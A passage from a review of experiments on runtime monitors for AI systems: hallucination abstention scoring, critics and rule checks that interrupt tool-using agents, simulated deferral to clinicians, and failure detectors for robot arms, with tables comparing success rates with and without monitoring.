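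Accuracy-only scoring necessarily rewards guessing, but these results complicate the claim that this reward explains how current models behave. OpenAI and Google both compete on accuracy-based tests, yet their leading models have hallucination rates from 4 to 59 percent. Developers evidently have considerable freedom to train models to abstain despite the scoring.

The scoring has also begun to change. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its general capability index, which gives a weight of 10 percent to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 percent to avoiding hallucination. For a model that gets 60 percent of the questions right and abstains on the rest, one more guess raises the index on average only if it has a better than 56 percent chance of being right. The same index gives 10 percent to HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam on which wrong guesses don't lower the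 score because only right answers count.

### Questions that have no answer

A question may also be impossible to answer as asked, however much the model knows. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets of such questions in *AbstentionBench*, including some with false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. They tested 20 language models and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training covers. Careful instructions led models to abstain more, but did not solve the problem.

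The effect of reasoning training fits the argument about rewards if that training gives credit only for correct final answers. It does not prove the argument, because such training also changes a model in other ways. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the wide differences on AA-Omniscience suggest that newer ones would vary considerably.

Details missing from a question are particularly hard to detect from the answer alone, so a monitor has to examine the question too. *Wrong with Confidence* includes questions that leave out whom or what they refer to. Models attempted to answer these questions 471 times, and 52 percent of the answers were wrong. Models stated their assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of the answers (5.7 percent). Wrong answers to these questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete questions. Repeated sampling may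 not help much either, because a model could make the same unstated assumption every time.

### Comparing a monitor with random abstention

Because random abstention also removes wrong answers, researchers can compare a monitor with random abstention at the same coverage:

expected share of wrong answers = share wrong without the monitor × coverage

A monitor beats this control only if the system is wrong more often on the cases it flags than on cases in general.

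Gurram applied this control to the tool-using agent from the first section, whose tasks involved simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. A simple text-matching score put the share of wrong answers at 55.8 percent without the monitor and 32.8 percent with it, a fall of 23 points. Random abstention would have reduced it to 37.1 percent, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from telling good answers from bad. (The table in the first section has slightly different figures because a language model marked those answers.)

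The monitor's two rules performed very differently. It abstained 139 times because the agent had made a second failed tool call, and the agent got 85 percent of those tasks wrong without the monitor. It abstained another 62 times because the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The agent got only 24 percent of those tasks wrong without the monitor, far below the base rate of 56 percent, so this rule did worse than abstaining at random. One reason is that it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures.

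On three agents built on open-weight models, the monitor as a whole did no better than chance. With Qwen2.5-7B, it abstained on 55 percent of tasks, and the share of wrong answers fell from 55.3 to 31.3 percent. The control, random abstention at the same rate, would have reduced the share to 24.7 percent.

All of these figures depend on how the study judges whether an answer is right. The stored reference answers mostly described the task, with phrases such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an answer could match the reference and still give the wrong temperature. Gurram's stricter program therefore recomputes what the tools should have returned and compares this with the agent's tool calls and final answer. The program disagreed with the majority of three human markers on 18 answers. The recomputed results supported the program in 16 of those cases and the markers in none.

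In the live comparison from the first section, this program marked 41 of 475 tasks right with the monitor and 144 without it. The monitor abstained on 186 tasks, and the unmonitored agent got 86 of those right, which explains most of the difference of 103. On the other 289 tasks, the unmonitored agent got 58 right and the monitored one 41. Since the monitor can only abstain, this remaining difference of 17 probably comes from variation between runs. Two identical runs of the agent get different marks on about 15 percent of tasks.

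Even leaving that variation aside, the monitor did worse than random selection. The unmonitored agent was wrong on 100 of the 186 tasks the monitor selected, whereas a random selection of the same size would have included about 130 wrong ones. An earlier version of the study described one setting of the monitor as beneficial overall, but Gurram has withdrawn that claim.

One problem is that the monitor reacts to tool errors, while many wrong answers come from tool calls that run normally. In a separate test, Gurram changed one detail of the agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester. Among runs with no tool errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26 to 71 percent. In a test on 374 tasks, the failed-call rule fired on 3.2 percent of the altered runs and 3.5 percent of the unaltered ones, so it did not detect the change.

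The rule's success also depended on a fault in the setup. The agent's instructions listed the tools but not the details each one required, which caused many failed calls. Once Gurram supplied those details, the rule fired on only 2.7 percent of runs, and the whole monitor did worse than random abstention. High precision measured on one version of an agent can disappear after an ordinary improvement to it.

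### Simulated deferral to clinicians

Medical researchers can add a fallback to the usual design without involving any clinicians. They take images that clinicians have already read and for which later tests established the true diagnosis. When the monitor flags an image, they replace the AI system's result with the clinician's recorded reading. They then compare the accuracy of the combination with that of the AI system alone and the clinicians alone.

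The best-known example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023. It compares the AI system's accuracy with that of clinicians' recorded readings in each range of the AI's confidence scores, and defers to clinicians in the ranges where they did better. On British breast-screening images, it produced 25 percent fewer false positives than the usual practice of two readers and an arbitrator, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66 percent less work for clinicians. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 percent when used with three of five commercial programs.

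These results, like those of the later chest X-ray comparison by Palomba and colleagues in the previous section, depend on the assumption that clinicians would read a deferred image just as they did in the recorded data. There, they saw an ordinary mix of cases, with no sign that an AI system had deferred any of them. After deployment, they would see mostly difficult images, perhaps with more time for each, and might treat the deferral itself as a sign of disease.

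The gain from deferral depends on how accurately clinicians read the deferred images. Suppose a monitor defers 20 percent of images, on which the AI system is right 70 percent of the time and the recorded readings are right 90 percent of the time. The simulation would show a gain of 4 percentage points in overall accuracy. If the clinicians' accuracy on these images fell to 80 percent in practice, the gain would be 2 points, and if it fell below 70 percent, deferral would lower overall accuracy. Their accuracy could also rise if a lighter workload gave them time to read more carefully. Experiments with clinicians, covered in a later section, are needed to find out which happens.

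### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

Cars, drones and aircraft use perception software to find objects in camera images or other sensor data. Many monitors for this software look for inputs unlike the training data, and researchers often test how well they detect such inputs. But the software can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and make a mistake on a familiar one, so a monitor can do very well on such a test and still miss most errors.

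Guerin and colleagues proposed three measures based on consequences instead. Safety gain is the harm the monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful work the system loses because of the monitor. Testers must first define harm and useful work. In the simplest case, each measure is a share of all inputs.

For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 images show fog, which the training data did not include. The software makes mistakes on 20 of the foggy images and 50 of the clear ones. A monitor with a perfect score for detecting fog flags all 100 foggy images but catches fewer than a third of the errors. It prevents 20 errors, a safety gain of 2 percent, and misses 50, a residual hazard of 5 percent. It also rejects 80 correct results, an availability cost of 8 percent.

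Dario and colleagues used these measures to evaluate their three monitors for runway detection. Without a monitor, the software made errors on about 20 percent of the images. Together, the three monitors caught about half of these errors, with an availability cost of about 0.3. If that measure is the share of all images with correct results that the monitors rejected, they rejected about 40 percent of the images, and about three quarters of the rejected results were correct. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 40 percent of the errors instead of about 50 percent.

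The monitor for unfamiliar images looked best in this first test because its safety gain was similar to the others' and its availability cost was much lower. Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images in various ways. The software made more errors, and most kinds of corruption triggered the monitor. It still prevented many errors, but it lost its advantage in availability cost. An operator who had chosen it from the first test alone would have expected far fewer unnecessary rejections in bad conditions than actually occurred.

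The same problem affects any threshold chosen on a fixed test set. Answers with a score of 0.8 may be right 80 percent of the time in the test but only 60 percent of the time with a new camera, hospital or group of users. The monitor still gives them a score of 0.8, so operators have to check a sample of recent answers to detect the change.

Counting errors image by image also ignores how the rest of the system handles them. An aircraft's vision system may miss the runway in one frame and detect it in the next, with no effect on the landing. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) therefore recommends testing the monitor within the whole system. In some studies, researchers run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous situations it prevents and the times it intervenes unnecessarily. The survey also describes a test on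 a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. Each landing zone has a safety score, so the researchers could measure whether the monitor led the drone to a safer place.

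## Controlled experiments on monitors that interrupt software agents

In 2026, several groups ran software agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor, and their results conflict. One monitor lowered an agent's success rate by more than 25 percentage points, while another raised the success rate by 21 points. The experiments differ in what the monitor checks, what it tells the agent, how often the agent fails without help, whether the agent can undo a mistake, and how much extra computation the monitored agent receives.

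### A critic that predicts failure

Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads an agent's run so far and estimates the probability that the run will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from recorded runs, labeling each step only by whether its whole run succeeded. Process reward models, a related kind of monitor, typically learn from data in which each step has its own label. On tasks it had not seen, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94.

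When the critic put the probability of failure above 60 percent, the monitor either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (undo-and-retry) or let the action stand and added a warning. The researchers tested both methods with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, for four variants in total. The agent could take at most 15 actions per task, and the monitor could intervene at most three times.

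The agents ran on three language models. The researchers tested them on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several facts; 30 assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and other tools; and 202 simulated household chores from ALFWorld. The researchers ran the tasks two or three times.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without monitor | Success with monitor (lowest and highest of four variants) |
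|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

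The clearest gain was 2.8 points, or about six more tasks out of 202, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld with the warning (p = 0.014). It comes from the best of four variants, so the true gain is probably smaller.

Much of MiniMax-M2.1's loss came from runs that never produced an answer. On HotPotQA, the share of such runs rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent. A run with Qwen-3-8B shows how this can happen. The agent was asked which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in the film *Scream 2*, and it knew the answer immediately. The critic intervened, so the agent started a search, which triggered another intervention. The agent used up its steps without answering.

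More detailed advice did not reliably help. When the researchers replaced the standard warning with one the agent's own model wrote for the situation, Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7 to 54.0 percent, still below the 57 percent it achieved alone. MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent.

### Poor prediction or costly interruption

Vasudev and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the interruptions themselves. To test this, they interrupted Qwen-3-8B at random steps on HotPotQA, about as often as the critic did. Success fell from 57 to 49 percent. When the critic chose the moments, success was 51 percent in this test and 54.7 percent in the main experiment. The critic's timing therefore recovered only 2 to 6 of the 8 points lost with random interruptions.

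Changing the critic's threshold did not remove the loss. At six thresholds from 40 to 90 percent, success varied between 43 and 54 percent with no steady trend. A critic with 14 billion parameters had an AUROC of at most 0.93, slightly lower than the small critic's.

However, the critic was probably less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In one round of 100 HotPotQA questions, it intervened three or more times on 78, including at least 36 of the 58 that Qwen-3-8B had answered correctly without it. One interruption can lead to another, which inflates the number of interventions. Still, the experiment is weak evidence of what accurate prediction could achieve, because the monitor interrupted most of the runs that would have succeeded without it.

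The researchers also estimated how much undo-and-retry would help if perfect prediction limited it to runs that fail without it. Success on HotPotQA would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Always choosing the better of two complete runs would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, so even with a perfect detector, starting again would be better than undoing one step. For Qwen-3-8B, undo-and-retry rescues about 18 percent of failing runs, while a fresh run rescues 26 percent by chance.

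In practice, someone or something has to recognise the better run. In a small test on tasks where only one of two runs had succeeded, the critic picked the successful run in 9 of 19 cases, no better than chance.

Every task that failed because of the monitor was one the agent alone solved within its first two steps. Forbidding interventions during those steps regained 2 to 3 points. But early interventions helped on ALFWorld. When the monitor had to wait longer there, the gain disappeared, and Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 4.3 percent of tasks with undo-and-retry and 5.8 percent with the warning.

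Because the effect depends so much on the agent and the tasks, Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the monitor. The operator uses the pilot to estimate the failure, recovery and disruption rates, and turns the monitor on only if the failure rate is safely above the threshold from the theory section. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, undo-and-retry raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate by 4.7 points. In the full test, the gain was 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on calibration.

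A pilot of this size can reveal a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's, but not a gain of 2 or 3 points. The researchers calculate that even 100 tasks with three runs each can reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more. They also caution that pilot results from one kind of task are unlikely to hold for another, and note that they tested only small critics, two simple interventions and one agent framework.

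### Checking facts instead of predicting failure

A monitor that can check whether an action breaks a known rule does not need to predict failure. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested such checks on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The booking tools carry out any well-formed command, even one the airline's rules forbid. For example, an agent can cancel a booking that does not qualify for cancellation, and the tool will report success. In 78 percent of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

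The researchers wrote four short programs that run before any command that changes a booking. Each reads the command and the database and applies one rule, such as which tickets qualify for cancellation. If the rule forbids the command, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

With these checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent in 250 runs. A repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. In the first experiment, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could be chance. The share of tasks on which all five attempts would succeed rose from 8 to 26 percent.

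A fixed rule can still block permitted commands. All 161 commands that the cancellation check blocked were forbidden, but the baggage check had a precision of only 5 percent, with 2 forbidden commands among the 42 it blocked. When the researchers removed the baggage check from a larger set of five checks, success rose by about 3 points.

Such checks add little when the tools already enforce the rules. In a retail version of the test, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent over 64 runs. The drop could be due to chance, but it also reflects a faulty check that rejected corrected commands. An operator who controls the tools can build the rules into them. Reddy and colleagues used the same 50 tasks throughout and did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would work as well as the checks.

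An agent can still fail its task after a monitor blocks a forbidden action. On one airline task, the agent kept triggering the same block and failed all five attempts. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing guardrails with four language models on three benchmarks, for 36 comparisons with an unguarded agent. The guarded agent completed fewer tasks in 26 of them. The two guardrails that check explicit rules did worse than no guardrail in 17 of 24 comparisons, and the one that uses a second language model to judge each action did worse in 9 of 12. Each agent attempted each task only once in these comparisons, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

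The paper's own system, Soteria, has the agent write a plan first. A proof checker tests whether the plan obeys the rules. A monitor then blocks any forbidden action, and the agent can use the plan to find what else it could do. In the paper's main result, Soteria's success rate is 1.7 times that of the best alternative, but a task counts as a success only if the agent broke no rule. That definition favours a monitor that blocks every violation. The table shows the share of tasks completed, whether or not the agent broke a rule, first with no guardrail and then with Soteria.

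| Agent's model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% → 60% | 27% → 35% | 12% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% → 62% | 38% → 46% | 14% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% → 70% | 39% → 56% | 16% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% → 88% | 54% → 90% | 30% → 19% |

Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files, documents and a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of them alone and 8 with Soteria.

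The monitor accounts for only part of the gains on the airline tasks. When He and colleagues added it to an agent that already had a checked plan, completion rose from 54 to 60 percent with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. Rule violations fell to zero, from 12 with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers corrected and added rules while reviewing the results, which gave the system some advantage on these tasks.

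Checks can also run after the agent finishes its work but before it delivers the answer. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested such checks on tasks in which an agent gathers figures with tools and reports a total. One check recalculates the total from the figures the agent received, and another confirms that the agent made all the necessary tool calls. Together they caught 96 percent of the failures and flagged none of 63 sound runs. A statistical monitor that looked for unusual behaviour caught 54 percent of the failures and flagged 17 percent of the sound runs.

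When a check failed, the system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts, told it which check had failed, and let it continue from there. Over 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52 to 73 percent. The system recovered 25 of 55 failed runs, or 45 percent, and caused no new failures because it never interrupted a run that was going well.

The gain would have been much smaller if the statistical monitor had triggered the repairs. It would have sent about 31 failed runs and 11 sound ones back for repair. At the same recovery rate, about 14 of the failed runs would have succeeded, for a net gain of between 3 and 14 runs, depending on how many of the sound runs failed the second time.

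### What the interruption tells the agent

The system's message also mattered. In Dubey's experiment, going back and retrying without a message recovered 16 percent of the failed runs. A general instruction to check the work again recovered 36 percent, as did a message with the detailed finding, which often included the correct total. A message that named the failed check without giving any figures recovered 45 percent. Only this last version's advantage over a plain retry remained statistically significant after correcting for testing several versions, so the ranking of the messages is uncertain.

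Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, separated the effect of a message's content from the effect of the interruption itself. They studied how a coding agent fails on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, and wrote instructions for recurring mistakes. For example, an agent may start a server, confirm that it works and finish, but the server shuts down when the agent's session ends. If the agent is about to finish without preventing this, the monitor sends an instruction to restart the server independently of the session and test it again.

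They then ran a randomised experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's middle-priced model in that series. On the 14 tasks to which the instructions applied, with two attempts each, the results were:

| Condition | Successful attempts (of 28) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11 | 39% |
| Specific instruction | 17 | 61% |
| General review message at the same moments | 10 | 36% |
| Instruction to verify the result on every task | 11 | 39% |
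| Request to reconsider the solution | 12 | 43% |

Results were 25 points higher with the specific instructions than with the general message (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 46 points, p = 0.061). The agents also took the desired corrective step more often, in 22 of 24 attempts with the specific instructions compared with 11 to 14 of 24 under the other conditions.

The general message did no clear harm, unlike the interruptions in the HotPotQA experiment. One possible reason is that most interventions in Agarwal and Jain's study came when the agent was about to finish, so there was less work left to disrupt.

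The experiment gives good evidence that specific advice can help with mistakes that researchers have already studied. The evidence is weaker for new tasks, because the researchers developed the instructions on the same tasks they tested. Agarwal and Jain also founded the company that develops the monitoring software. On 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, success rose by 3 to 6 points with each of three models, but none of these gains was statistically clear. With the cheapest model, the monitor intervened on only 12 tasks, yet results changed on 25, so at least 13 of the changes had nothing to do with an intervention.

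### How often the agent already fails

According to the theory, a monitor is more likely to help an agent that often fails, provided that the recovery and disruption rates stay the same. The critic's results on HotPotQA and ALFWorld fit this prediction, but those on GAIA do not. Qwen-3-8B failed 81 percent of the GAIA tasks without the critic. Given the recovery and disruption rates that Vasudev and colleagues measured for this agent, the critic should have raised its success rate by about 10 points. Instead, the rate fell by 4 to 10 points. GLM-4.7 should have gained about 11 points but lost 3 to 11. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so chance could explain part of the gap, but a high failure rate was not enough to ensure a gain.

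A further test supports the same conclusion. Qwen-3-8B failed 90 percent of a set of coding tasks in which it had to write the whole solution in one step. Its success rate was 7.8 percent with undo-and-retry, compared with 10 percent without the monitor, and the warning made no difference. The agent had no further steps in which to use the feedback.

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a weak agent, Qwen3.5-9B, in more detail. Its monitor uses a language model to watch the agent's recent steps. The monitor asks for a corrected action if the agent produces an invalid one, gives advice if the agent is stuck or reasons without evidence, and saves lessons from interventions that seem to have worked. The researchers compared it with four earlier monitors on four benchmarks.

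Sentry raised the agent's average score on an online shopping benchmark from 0.17 to 0.47, and the share of 50 software problems it solved from 20 to 30 percent. The earlier monitors scored below the unassisted agent in 5 of 16 comparisons, mostly by small amounts. When Sentry gave advice without first deciding whether the agent needed any, the shopping score fell to 0.14, below that of the unassisted agent.

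In the most informative part of the study, the researchers took 200 moments at which Sentry was about to give advice and continued the run from each one twice, once with the advice and once without. The final score was higher with the advice in 74 cases, the same in 101 and lower in 25. By Sentry's assessment, the agent got past the problem in 60.5 percent of the runs with advice and 33.5 percent of those without. So the agent often recovered without advice, even when Sentry had correctly detected a problem.

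A monitor can also help agents that fail less often, if it rarely disrupts runs that are going well. With the airline checks of Reddy and colleagues, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, although the researchers did not repeat the test and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini gained only slightly more. GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes, and the checks intervened in only 43 of 250 runs.

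Evidence from agents that succeed almost every time is weaker. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, reports that a working agent system's success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points and its token use fell by 44 percent after it began using a monitor that looks for risky sequences of actions. The comparison covers 101 runs before the change and 246 after, with an overall success rate of 92.5 percent. This implies about 12 failures before and 14 after, so chance could explain the higher success rate. The users' tasks may also have changed between the two periods.

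### Whether the agent can undo a mistake

If an agent cannot reverse an action, the monitor has to intervene before it happens. The airline checks do so because a cancelled booking cannot be restored. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent has to recover data from a damaged database, and opening the file can alter the evidence. Agarwal and Jain's monitor blocks the agent from opening the database until the agent has made a complete copy. All four attempts with this rule succeeded, compared with three of four without it, but four attempts per condition are too few to show a difference.

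Undoing an action reduces the harm from a false alarm but does not eliminate it, because the agent still has a reason to reconsider a correct answer after the environment is restored. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 53.3 to 54.7 percent of the time with undo-and-retry and 49.7 to 51.3 percent with the warning, both lower than with no intervention.

Going back also fails to help if the cause of the problem is still there. Dubey introduced five kinds of fault into 25 runs, and a retry fixed only one kind, in which the agent had drifted from its goal, in four of five cases. If a tool was broken, a retry produced the same bad result. The monitor could still save time by ending looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

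A monitor may also have little time to intervene. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs that Dubey analysed, 61 percent ended within three steps of the first sign of trouble. The statistical monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 there, but it caught only about 5 percent of the failures at a setting meant to flag 5 percent of sound runs.

### Whether the comparison gives both sides the same computation

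Retrying after an alarm gives an agent a second chance, which helps even without a monitor. In Dubey's experiment, a retry without a message accounts for about 7 of the 21 points gained. The remaining 14 or so come from telling the agent which check failed. The system needed only about one extra model call per run on average.

Few of the other studies include such a control. Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the unassisted agent, and Ji and colleagues did not test the unassisted agent with that many tokens. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as an unguarded agent, so part of its advantage may come from the extra reasoning that goes into the plan. On Toolathlon, Soteria was cheaper with all four models, but two of them completed fewer tasks.

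The airline checks need no extra model calls, though the agent may take more steps after a block. In the randomised Terminal-Bench experiment, the runs with specific instructions cost $19.92 and those without intervention cost $23.22, so extra spending cannot explain the higher success rate. The instructions for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive model, were much broader. They led to interventions on 81 of 87 tasks and raised the cost by 48 percent and the success rate by 5 points.

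Early stopping reduces computation. *Learn then Bet* trained a monitor on 180 runs of a small coding agent to recognise signs such as repeated failed actions and tool errors. The monitor stopped 32 of 120 new runs. Of those 32, 29 would have failed and 3 would have succeeded, so the number of tasks solved fell from 22 to 19. The share of correct solutions rose, as the first section reported, only because the agent delivered fewer wrong ones.

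Stopping 32 runs at random would have removed about 6 successful runs on average, so the monitor did better than random stopping usually would. But random stopping would remove 3 or fewer about one time in ten, so the advantage is uncertain.

The monitor also cut token use by about a third, which helps an operator with more tasks than it can afford to run. At the same total cost, the agent could attempt about 183 similar tasks with the monitor instead of 120 without it, and would solve about 29 instead of 22.

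## Robot experiments with failure detectors and safety overrides

A robot's mistakes can be harder to undo than a software agent's. A software agent can often restore a file or repeat a search, but a robot that knocks over a cup cannot fix the mistake just by moving its arm back.

Most recent experiments use robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few, then takes new images and plans again. Researchers call such a trained controller a policy. According to *SAFE* (2025), these policies succeed in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30 to 60 percent of attempts at new ones.

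### How a failure detector works

The detector in *SAFE* is a probe trained on both successful and failed runs, similar to the probes that score language models' answers. Each time the policy plans its next movements, the probe produces a failure score. If the score rises above a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. Failing runs from different tasks produce similar internal values, so the detector can recognise failures on tasks it has not seen.

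Failed runs can be expensive or dangerous to collect, so some detectors learn only from successful ones. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm if the policy's internal values are far from those in its training data, or if its new plan contradicts the part of the old plan that the robot has not yet carried out. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) requires both unfamiliar camera images and a wide spread among the movements the policy might make next, because policies can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. This avoids some false alarms, but the detector misses failures that show only one sign.

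### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is the usual way to cap the false alarm rate. In its simplest form, the operator collects successful runs and records the highest failure score in each. With 99 runs and a cap of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of these scores. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 percent chance of scoring above the threshold.

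*SAFE* and Römer and colleagues use a version in which the threshold changes during the run. They compute the average score at each moment from some of the calibration runs. They use the others to set the threshold far enough above that average for the chosen share of runs to stay below it throughout. The cap therefore applies to whole runs, however many times the detector checks each one.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new successful runs are like random draws from the same pool. Even then, the cap holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration runs, the true false alarm rate for a given threshold would usually be between 2 and 10 percent. The guarantee also covers only successful runs, so a detector can meet it and still miss most failures.

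A monitor's false alarm rate can rise far above the cap it was tuned to when conditions change. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tuned several monitors on recorded runs to flag 5 percent of the successful ones. On other tasks, a detector modelled on *SAFE* flagged 26.5 percent of successful runs, while a simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm has stopped moving for too long, flagged about 7 percent.

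A detector's ranking of cases can also get worse, and a new threshold does not fix that. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a detector on runs in which something blocked part of the camera's view. It picked out the steps just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972, but its AUROC was only 0.689 on runs with a shaking camera.

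*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. On a physical robot, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another, averaged over a range of thresholds. However, well over half of the runs failed, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 0.73 with the first policy and 0.77 with the second.

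### Studies that stop at the alarm

At least six papers from 2025 and 2026 report how well a detector recognises failures, but not whether acting on its alarms helps the robot complete more tasks. They are *SAFE*, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), *FailureSpot* (2026), and the papers by Römer and colleagues, Seligmann and colleagues, and Rajaprakash and colleagues. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also demonstrates alarms leading to corrections, such as steering the arm towards the right compartment of a dish rack, but it presents these demonstrations as a proof of concept and gives no success rate.

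Detection results vary considerably. In simulation, *SAFE* had an average AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks. The detectors in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* reached a balanced accuracy of about 76 percent, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged. Seligmann and colleagues tested six tasks on physical robots, with about 80 runs for each policy. Their combined detector separated failures from successes perfectly for one policy on a kitchen task, but scored only 0.63, where 1 is perfect, for another policy on a task with cups.

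*SAFE* also includes 13 tasks on a physical robot, each with 30 successful and 30 failed runs. Precision would be lower with a policy that fails in fewer than half of its runs.

Some monitors score high almost entirely because failed runs last longer than successful ones. In the simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, all 262 failures ended at the time limit, so counting the steps in a finished run separated failures from successes perfectly. The monitor that checks for a motionless arm had an AUROC of 0.979 on whole runs, but 0.637 on only the early part of each run.

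An alarm can also be unnecessary even when it correctly detects an error. *FailureSpot* examined 500 runs for each of three policies frame by frame. In some runs, the robot strayed from its task, recovered without help and succeeded.

### Task success with and without the intervention

In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) use a detector much like the one in *SAFE*. When it fires, the arm retraces its recent path and the policy tries again. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) instead gives the policy an image of a familiar situation to aim for. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a general vision-language model, GPT-6 Astra, check the robot's progress every few seconds. If the robot is stuck or has the wrong object, the model rewords the instruction. If that fails, the model briefly moves the arm itself. All results in the table come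 from simulation.

| Source | Policy and tasks | Success without monitor | Success with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landeg and Tambe | SmolVLA, long tasks | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| Landeg and Tambe | π0-FAST, long tasks | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| Landeg and Tambe | π0.5, long tasks | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| *Back to the Familiar Future* | UD-VLA, deliberately disturbed | 56.3% | 64.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, kitchen tasks | 57.5% | 70.5% |

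These gains are larger and more consistent than those from the critic that interrupted software agents on HotPotQA. One likely reason is that the robot detectors interrupt fewer runs that would have succeeded. In recorded runs, the detector for π0.5 flagged 80 percent of failures and only 2 percent of successes.

Lowering that detector's threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 raised its detection rate to 96 percent and its false alarm rate to 6.1 percent. When the arm retraced a fixed 50 steps, π0.5 succeeded 95.6 percent of the time, still more often than without the monitor. When the arm could retrace up to 150 steps, success fell to 92.8 percent, about two points lower than without the monitor. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the longer retreats used up too much of the time limit.

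On shorter tasks, where the three policies already succeeded 85 to 99 percent of the time, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.1. The main experiments do not include retreats at random moments, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on the detector's timing. Extra time does not explain the gain, because both sides of the comparison had the same time limit.

Shen and colleagues ran a more informative control, testing the policy on the same 200 scenes while a program repeated the original instruction every eight seconds.

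| Condition | Recovered (of 85 failures) | Disrupted (of 115 successes) | Total successes (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated instruction | 17 | 19 | 113 |
| Monitor using GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 12 | 126 |
| Monitor using GPT-6 Astra | 37 | 11 | 141 |

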